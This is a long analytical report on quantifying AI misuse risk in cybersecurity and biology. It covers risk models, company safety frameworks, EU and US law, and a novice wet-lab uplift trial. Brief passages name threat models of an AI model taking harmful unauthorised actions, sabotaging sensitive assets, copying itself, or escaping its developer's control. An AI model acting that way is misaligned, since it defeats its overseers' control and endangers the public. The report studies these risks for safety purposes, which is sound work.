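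The researchers also considered a model that could do every task in both sets, and the estimated risk rose significantly again. For an attack on a large infrastructure site, the simulated experts predicted that existing AI couldn't help much with sophisticated exploits, but a model able to do every task probably could. If that is right, scores could rise for some time with little effect on risk until the model overcomes a particular obstacle. However, this prediction rests on simulated opinion, and nobody has observed the pattern in practice.

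No single part of the estimate accounted for most of the increase in risk across the nine scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares the parts on a logarithmic scale, which turns effects that multiply into shares that add up. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies the attempts each one makes by 1.5, the chance of success by 1.2 and the damage by 1.1. The risk is then multiplied by 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about four. On this scale, the number of attackers accounts for half of the increase and the chance of success for 13%. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of the scenarios, but each of the other parts contributed substantially in some.

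The researchers could compare human and simulated experts only for the ransomware scenario. The two groups gave similar probabilities, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. The humans estimated a much larger increase in total risk, sometimes more than ten times as large. The figures for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, though they think comparisons between scenarios can help set priorities.

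Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the results for a model that can do every task may now be more relevant. Once a model can do them all, the two sets of tasks can't measure further improvement, and the researchers would have to choose harder tasks and consult the experts again.

### Using evidence from one step to judge the others

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) aim to determine when the risk from a model has become intolerable, so that crossing that threshold can trigger a response such as a pause or an audit. They propose calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each item depends on the items that lead to it.

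Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mainly to combine the steps of one attack. They can't use their network to calculate, for example, how success at one stage changes the chance of success at a stage that isn't next to it. Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider system, including defences, and to update the estimates as test results and reports of attacks come in. They use phishing as their example.

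Assessors can underestimate the chance that an attack succeeds if they ignore the links between its steps. Suppose an attack has three steps, and assessors think a new model is equally likely to be weak or strong. An attacker has a 20% chance of passing each step with a weak model and an 80% chance with a strong one. The average for each step is 50%, so an assessor who treats the steps as independent will put the chance of passing all three at 0.5³, or 12.5%. But the true chance is 0.2³ = 0.8% if the model is weak and 0.8³ = 51.2% if it is strong, which averages 26%, more than twice the assessor's estimate.

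Evidence about one bottleneck can change the estimate for steps that nobody has tested. Suppose an attacker using the model gets past the first step. This is four times as likely with a strong model as with a weak one, so the chance that the model is strong rises from 50% to 80%. The chance of passing both remaining steps is then 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 52%, compared with 25% if the steps were independent.

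The approach has its own drawbacks. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so it is awkward to represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The number of probabilities needed also grows quickly, so that an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and there is little data to base them on. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues compare the two methods and conclude that different decisions may need different models. Deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold requires precision around that threshold, while choosing between safeguards requires an accurate picture of the steps they would interrupt.

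### An epidemic caused by a lone attacker

Luca Righetti applied similar reasoning to biology, where there are far fewer past attacks to learn from, in a 2025 model for GovAI. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the model starts with a hypothetical result in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to do a certain kind of demanding laboratory work by 10 percentage points. Six parameters connect that change to the risk of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

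| | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Reviewers' median estimate of that chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

A chance of 0.15% a year corresponds to about one epidemic every 670 years, and 1.0% to one a century. The expected deaths are an average over many possible years, nearly all of which have no such epidemic. All of these estimates have wide ranges.

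Dividing the simulation's death figures by the chance of an epidemic may not give the expected deaths per epidemic. Dividing 2,000 by 0.15% gives about 1.3 million, and dividing 14,000 by 1.0% gives 1.4 million. Whether these results are valid depends on whether each figure is a mean or a median, and on whether the simulation links the chance of an epidemic to its severity. Even if they are valid, a few very severe simulated epidemics could account for most of the average, so 1.3 million deaths may not be typical.

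The reviewers' estimates are lower than the model's, but they rise sixfold, close to the model's increase of nearly sevenfold. The size of the increase may therefore be more reliable than either absolute figure. This agreement would be stronger support if the reviewers had never seen the model, since people who review a finished estimate tend to stay close to it.

Under Righetti's model, the purpose of a laboratory study is to measure how many more people can complete the work with AI. The model doesn't show that AI has increased that number, and the laboratory trial of AI models from mid-2025 found no significant increase.

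### Links between the steps

The most common technical objection to these models is that the steps aren't independent. Any two parameters might be linked, and *n* parameters form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters have 10 possible links and ten have 45. Experts who have spent weeks estimating the parameters are unlikely to estimate 45 links as well.

Murray and colleagues deal with part of the problem. They ask experts for the chance that an attacker passes each step, given that the attacker has passed the one before. They also tie the estimates to the model's test scores, which captures some of the tendency for its abilities to improve together. Each simulation run draws all its values from one expert's estimates, so one person's high estimates aren't mixed with another's low ones.

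They don't measure how the chance of success affects the number of attackers, although an attack that works more often should attract more people. If AI doubled the chance of success and this doubled the number of attackers, the risk would quadruple. If the estimate left out this effect, the estimated risk would only double. Experts may allow for the effect when they estimate the number of attackers, but the method doesn't ensure that they do.

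In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to keep models small. Each added link brings another uncertain number, which can do more harm than good. A simple model will still be wrong, but assessors know the likely direction of the error. When AI improves several steps at once, treating them as independent usually makes the risk look too low, as it did in the three-step example. Assessors can leave a margin for that error even if they can't calculate its size.

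### Checking estimates of rare events

Nobody can check a model of AI-assisted epidemic risk against records, as insurers can with floods, because no AI-assisted epidemic has happened. Waiting would help very little, because ten years without such an epidemic would barely favour a low estimate over a high one. The chance of seeing none in ten years would be 98.5% if the true annual chance were 0.15%, and still 90% if it were 1.0%.

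Researchers can still check parts of an estimate, for example by comparing the results of uplift studies with what the experts predicted. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies begin. Cyberattacks also leave more evidence than epidemics do. The prediction in one of the ransomware scenarios is that once models can do every BountyBench task, attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Proving that AI caused the increase would be hard, because models and attacks are both changing quickly, but if no increase appeared, there would be good reason to doubt the estimate.

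Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total harm but both predict that one safeguard would reduce it more than another, which could be enough to choose between the safeguards. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about which step is the bottleneck.

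Even a correct estimate can go out of date, because bottlenecks move as attackers and defenders adapt. The cyber study doesn't consider in detail how defenders would respond to better-equipped attackers. Workshop participants generally agreed that assessors should revise a risk model when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. For example, they might revise it after a much more capable AI system is released or a new kind of attack is discovered. Participants also recommended recording the assumption behind each number, so that assessors can see which assumptions a new event has undermined.

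### Scenarios chosen by hand

The estimates also depend on which scenarios the researchers include. The example categories that Murray and colleagues give could produce 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, but the cyber study covers nine scenarios. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common, were realistic and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They acknowledge a bias towards familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible, but it becomes less so over longer periods or if AI improves faster.

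The standard way to allow for missing routes in a Bayesian network is to add a "leak", the chance that an attack succeeds by a route that isn't in the network. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Someone who accepts the argument for counting raw capability could set it higher and increase it as models become more capable. If the listed routes have a 2% chance of success and the leak is 1%, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or just under 3%. If every listed route is blocked, the total is 1%. Nobody has the data to say what the leak should be, but setting it to zero assumes the list of routes is complete, and Murray and colleagues say they don't claim to have included every route.

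## What company safety frameworks and laws count

AI companies and lawmakers mostly use both pathways and raw capability. Most of their rules follow the pattern the Frontier Model Forum described for companies, in which a pathway to severe harm is the reason to test an ability, and a high enough level of that ability triggers safeguards.

Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's count that nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds. It adds that the thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or check whether a model has crossed one.

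### How OpenAI chooses which dangers to track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the role of pathways most explicitly. OpenAI tracks an ability, which means testing for it before major releases, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
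- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: the same actor couldn't cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it once it was under way.

The first of the five criteria requires a pathway to be credible but not necessarily complete. Three areas met all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

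In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked list to a list of areas for further research. One reason was that anyone trying to build a bomb would struggle to get fissile material and specialised equipment. Another was that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The first reason is close to the pathway view, in which a blocked step can justify not tracking an ability. OpenAI didn't treat the risk as zero, though, and it still builds in refusals for requests about weapons and tests how well they work.

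OpenAI sets two thresholds for each tracked area. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it compares the model's assistance with the tools available in 2021.

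The fixed date prevents a series of small improvements from going unnoticed. If five models in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by 30% over the previous model, no single release looks dramatic, but the last model makes success about 3.7 times (1.3⁵) as likely as it was at the start.

A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity by removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI sets test scores that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold, but an internal safety group judges whether it has, based on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

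### The "Critical" cyber level

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is closer to raw capability. A model meets it in either of two ways:

- With tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and develop working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

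Neither condition mentions an attacker, a motive or an amount of damage. OpenAI includes these in its reason for setting the level, which is that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. When it announced the two levels, OpenAI similarly said that a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones.

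GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that early test results were strong enough that the company couldn't rule out Critical capability. OpenAI tightened security without waiting for confirmation and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered two, so the decision involved some judgement about how far the results would generalise.

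OpenAI considered pathways again once the model had crossed the threshold. It listed two that its safeguards had to cover: malicious people using Astra, and Astra taking harmful, unauthorised actions. The company delayed parts of Astra's development while it worked on safeguards for both, concluded that they were sufficient, and released the model on 3 September. At first, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

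These rules may soon change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the September decision still used the 2025 definition.

### Anthropic's threshold for scarce expertise

Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* eight times since 2023. The version that took effect in July 2026 has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, and each specifies an actor.

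The lower threshold concerns uplift to one type of actor, people with basic technical backgrounds (such as an undergraduate science degree). A model crosses it if it can significantly help them create or obtain, and then deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. To meet it, a model must be able to replace "the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities that, without the model, would need to recruit one of a few hundred top specialists. An earlier version, from March 2025, instead set a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic revised the wording in May 2026 to better match the danger it had in mind.

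This threshold focuses on one obstacle, but it also requires a complete attack pathway, because the team must be able to get from design to deployment with the model's help. A model that replaces the specialist might still fall below the threshold if another obstacle would stop the team.

Anthropic's other two thresholds depend less on what a human attacker lacks. One applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly sabotage them, so it depends on how people use a model as well as on its abilities. Anthropic will consider a model to have crossed the other threshold, which concerns automated research, if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to be doubling the pace of AI progress. This threshold doesn't require any particular harm to follow. Anthropic set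 it because it thinks very fast AI progress could quickly bring on many other dangers.

A company can also stop using an ability as a trigger for stronger protections. Anthropic's first policy required them for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 the company made this ability a checkpoint that prompts more testing instead. It explained that it had set the original trigger partly to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought this level of ability justified the protections.

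Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic noted in a 2025 version that such abilities might need a threshold but didn't define one, then dropped the category in February 2026. To comply with California law, however, the company publishes a separate framework that covers cyber offence and sorts models' abilities into tiers.

The February rewrite also weakened the link between thresholds and action. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. Its regular risk reports must explain how abilities, threats and safeguards fit together and estimate the remaining risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about such limits is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow, but raises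 the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

### Google DeepMind's outcome test

In the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind sets its cyberattack threshold at uplift sufficient "for additional expected harm at severe scale", according to Anterola and colleagues. They call this threshold outcome-based and OpenAI's capability-based, and point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold.

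Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $400 million, so the model adds $300 million. If the company gives the model only to vetted users, and this cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $30 million. Only the unrestricted release would exceed an outcome-based threshold of $100 million in added harm. A capability-based threshold would give the same result for both releases, because the model can do the same things in each.

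The outcome-based approach is closer to the definition of risk, but it is harder to apply. Anterola and colleagues tried to translate the companies' thresholds into expected harm. They produced an illustrative estimate for cyberattacks, using their own assumptions for many of the numbers, but found too little evidence to support any figure for biology. A company could wait a long time for a good estimate of expected harm in biology, which is one reason to let a capability test trigger the safeguards.

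### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, describes threat scenarios that could lead to them, and examines whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of those scenarios. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, the company stops development.

Requiring that a model "uniquely enable" a scenario combines two conditions. The model has to make the whole scenario possible, so help with one step isn't enough. It also has to do something that other means can't, which makes this partly a test of marginal risk. Read literally, the second condition oddly implies that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would uniquely enable anything, because an attacker could always use the other one.

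The test is less strict than it sounds, because it applies only to Meta's top level of risk, the only level at which a model's development can be stopped. A model at the level below gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario without enabling anyone to complete it. Meta's framework rules out releasing such a model until safeguards reduce the risk.

OpenAI was still using a version of the idea in late 2026. It credits Meta's framework with influencing its five criteria, and its "net new" criterion closely resembles "uniquely enable". But OpenAI uses this criterion to choose which areas to test. It doesn't clear an individual model on the grounds that another company's model could do the same harm. It may, under strict conditions, adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

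### xAI's answer rate

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 takes a different approach. For biological and chemical weapons, its main limit is that a deployed model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. This measures how well the safeguards work. It provides little information about how much the answers would help anyone.

The limit is easy to check, unlike phrases such as "severe scale", but it may allow more than it seems to. If a model answers 4% of restricted requests and a user tries 20 phrasings of one, each with an independent chance of being answered, the chance of at least one answer is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%.

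The table compares the five companies' triggers.

| Company | Version of the framework | What triggers safeguards or limits release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic training; replacing the scarce experts needed for new weapons | Uplift to an actor; a bottleneck |
| OpenAI | April 2025, still in use in September 2026 | Meaningful help to novices in biology; removing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks; attacking many hardened systems unaided | Uplift to an actor; a bottleneck; a measured skill |
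| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Enough help with cyberattacks to add severe expected harm | Uplift, judged by its outcome |
| Meta | February 2025 | Uniquely enabling a threat scenario, or significant uplift towards one | A whole scenario; uplift |
| xAI | August 2025 | Answering one in 20 or more restricted questions | Performance of the safeguards |

All these thresholds cover dangers that somebody has already thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and some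 frameworks have changed since. The scores still suggest that companies have adopted capability thresholds without accepting one of the main arguments for them, which is that assessors will overlook some pathways.

### Stricter protections for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not shown that the model needed them. The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic science backgrounds obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

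The preparations began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was far enough below the threshold to keep the ordinary protections, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. It decided to apply the stricter protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established a need for them, because it wanted them ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice in making them work.

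Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of these tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold, which it said takes longer as models get closer to it. It concluded only that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3, and it reserved the right to return to the ordinary protections if further tests showed they were enough.

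This decision followed naturally from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which was in force at the time. It let a model keep the ordinary protections only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic no longer had enough evidence that Opus 4 was safely below them, so the policy required stronger protections even without proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic did have that evidence for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, which it released at the same time under the ordinary protections.

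Anthropic used attack pathways to decide what its protections should cover. It had consulted biosecurity experts, who described the relevant work as knowledge-intensive, prone to failure and often dependent on one or more bottleneck steps. They thought a model would help mostly through repeated conversations over a long period. Anthropic therefore focused more on defending against techniques that could reliably and repeatedly get past a model's refusals than on stopping the model from giving out single, widely available facts. Its main new measure was a set of separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of harmful content. It also strengthened its security against theft of the model. The company accepted that its filters would sometimes block legitimate work and would use some extra computing power.

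### A "High" rating for ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. The model could browse the web, run code and work through long tasks by itself. OpenAI defined High capability in biology as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated the model as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards, but acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could give a novice that help.

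The model did no better than its predecessors on 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest of the models tested but below the median expert, who scored 42%. It did better on tasks that required thorough searching. SecureBio gave it ten very hard questions that depended on finding obscure publications, and it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 had averaged 1.5.

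OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version of ChatGPT agent that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could substantially help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement, partly because the model made mistakes that could set someone back by months. An assessor who cleared any model that couldn't solve every necessary step could have used this gap to rate ChatGPT agent below High.

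OpenAI's reason for not doing so was that enough small improvements would take a model across the threshold. Its previous models were already close, and the new one was somewhat better. The company preferred to act before it could identify exactly which release had crossed.

The company's researchers publicly defended the choice. One said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure the model would enable a novice (Fortune, 2025). The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review.

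The two companies faced slightly different uncertainties. Anthropic had seen a marked jump in ability and had a rule that required evidence of safety, while OpenAI had seen a small step and judged it by the trend. Both had based their thresholds on a credible pathway, and neither waited for evidence that somebody could complete it. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in the same words, and in August 2026 it treated new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

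### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses capability to determine which general-purpose models face its strictest duties. Those duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and a model enters that category by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard rises as the best models improve, and it doesn't refer to any particular harm.

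Because capability is hard to measure, the Act uses computing power as a substitute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so falls under the rules, if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about four months to do that many. A developer whose model exceeds the limit can seek an exemption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, doesn't pose systemic risk.

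Pathways are covered by the Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, then model how the risk could develop and estimate it. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues note, doesn't define them, and specialists don't agree on what they are.

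To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories to the Code must divide each risk into measurable tiers defined by what a model can do, though they may also include other measures, such as estimates of risk. A company can therefore write a detailed scenario for a biological attack and still rely largely on test scores to decide when to act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses computing power to decide which models it covers, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. But its central definition describes a chain of events. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological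 or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

Because the threshold applies to a single incident, it can leave out large losses spread across many attacks. If criminals used a model to break into 10,000 companies in separate attacks and did $200,000 of damage to each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. An assessor who added up the expected harm over a year would treat those attacks as a very serious risk.

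The law also excludes risks from information that a model provides if the same information is publicly available, in a substantially similar form, from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This answers the objection that counting raw capability would make textbooks and search engines count too. Because the source can't be another such model, a developer also can't excuse its model by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the exclusion covers information, and much of a model's help consists of applying information to a particular problem. The exclusion covers a published protocol, but probably not advice on why someone's attempt at the protocol failed, since no public source contains that advice.

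SB 53 leaves it to the largest developers to turn this definition into tests. They must publish frameworks that explain, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but a vaguely worded threshold would be hard to break, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

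New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anterola and colleagues report that it uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An incident report can reveal a pathway that nobody had listed, but only after something has gone wrong.

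### The June 2026 export-control order

The US government took its strongest action against released models without relying on any of these definitions. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes these events.

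An executive order from the same month had called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to require licences. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Outsiders have little basis for judging what officials counted when they acted against Anthropic's models. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies can read OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds and argue about whether a model has crossed one. Without published criteria for the government's decisions, a developer can't tell whether to respond with lower test scores, stronger safeguards or evidence that a pathway is blocked.

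## Evidence from biology on whether laboratory skill still holds novices back

OpenAI and Anthropic both judge a model's biological danger partly by how much it would help people with only basic scientific training. This makes sense if those people now fail because they lack expertise that a model can supply. Textbooks and papers contain much of that expertise, and models have learned a great deal of it. The dispute is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by doing. Laboratory skill will remain a barrier, however well models answer questions, if an attacker needs years of practice to acquire it, but it may already be a weak barrier if a few weeks are enough.

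### Why weapons programmes failed

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the best-known historical case for a lasting barrier in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied the records of state and terrorist programmes. She found that developing bioweapons was slow and expensive, and that the results rarely matched expectations, however much a programme spent. Living organisms are sensitive to handling and can behave unpredictably, so a written procedure may not be enough for someone else to repeat the work. In her account, the greatest obstacle was lack of access to specialised knowledge.

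She also argued that this knowledge depends on how a programme is organised. A programme makes progress when its scientists can build up experience and pass it on to one another, and secrecy hinders both. Aum Shinrikyo's failures fit this pattern.

Models that answer a scientist's questions at any hour might now replace some of the advice that isolated researchers lacked, but they can't easily replace a team whose members learn by watching one another. State programmes also had military aims, so their failures are weaker evidence that someone with a cruder plan would fail.

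### Skills that take weeks and judgement that takes years

SecureBio published a reply in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term for very different things, which makes the barrier look higher than it is. They cite a common division into three kinds:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could put into words but usually hasn't, such as how a carpenter decides that timber is dry enough to use.
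- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the balance needed to ride a bicycle.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group that works together, such as a surgical team.

A model could plausibly help most with the first kind, because that kind can be put into words. Someone can learn from a model what they are probably doing wrong with their hands, but they still have to practise.

Jia and colleagues think it matters more how long each skill takes to learn, and whether a dangerous outcome requires it.

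| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Working out the cause of an unfamiliar failure | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a barrier for novices, since developing it takes years of practice and usually a mentor. But they think basic laboratory skills are a weak barrier, because many people already have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, thousands of students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year, and amateurs work in community laboratories.

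These numbers show that many people can learn basic laboratory work, but most of them had a teacher, and an attacker working in secret might not have one. The times in the table are estimates, not measurements, by scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

The main disagreement is about which skills an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. If they are right, a novice's lack of expert judgement offers little protection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes largely from programmes with more ambitious aims, so both sides could be right about the cases they have in mind. The question is hard to settle in public because a full answer would describe the route.

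### A trial with 153 novices

It is easier to test how far novices get without a teacher. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the laboratory trial that CSIS compared with the protocol-writing study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest of its kind.

From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using models, but no lessons in laboratory work. The researchers told participants what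 to achieve but not how. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks were core tasks, which represent skills used in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three. Four people with models did, compared with five without. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the group with models, and the 95% interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

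| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Core: growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Core: producing a low-risk virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

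None of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models completed that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would be significant by chance. People with models also completed this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

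The results fit part of SecureBio's scale. More than half of the novices learned to grow cells within eight weeks without an AI model or a teacher, but few managed the harder tasks. The success with cells surprised the researchers, who had expected growing them to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

Success at the different steps in the trial also wasn't independent. In the internet-only group, 18.4% assembled the DNA and 11.8% produced the virus. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt the virus task, so everyone who produced the virus had also grown cells. If success at DNA assembly and virus production were unrelated, about 2.2% of the group (0.184 × 0.118) should have completed all three tasks. The actual figure was 6.6%, because the same people tended to succeed at both. An assessor who multiplied the DNA and virus success rates would have underestimated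 the share of novices who completed all three tasks by a factor of three.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could change the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. This rules out the large benefit the researchers had planned for, but not a doubling of the number of novices who succeed.

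The researchers therefore combined the data from all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but the interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

People with models also got further on tasks they didn't finish. The paper reports higher completion rates for them at 21 of the 22 steps it tracked, while Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the count as 16 of 17. Either count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. If models mainly helped people get started, that alone could put their group ahead at many later steps.

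The low success rates surprised most specialists. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table shows each group's median prediction.

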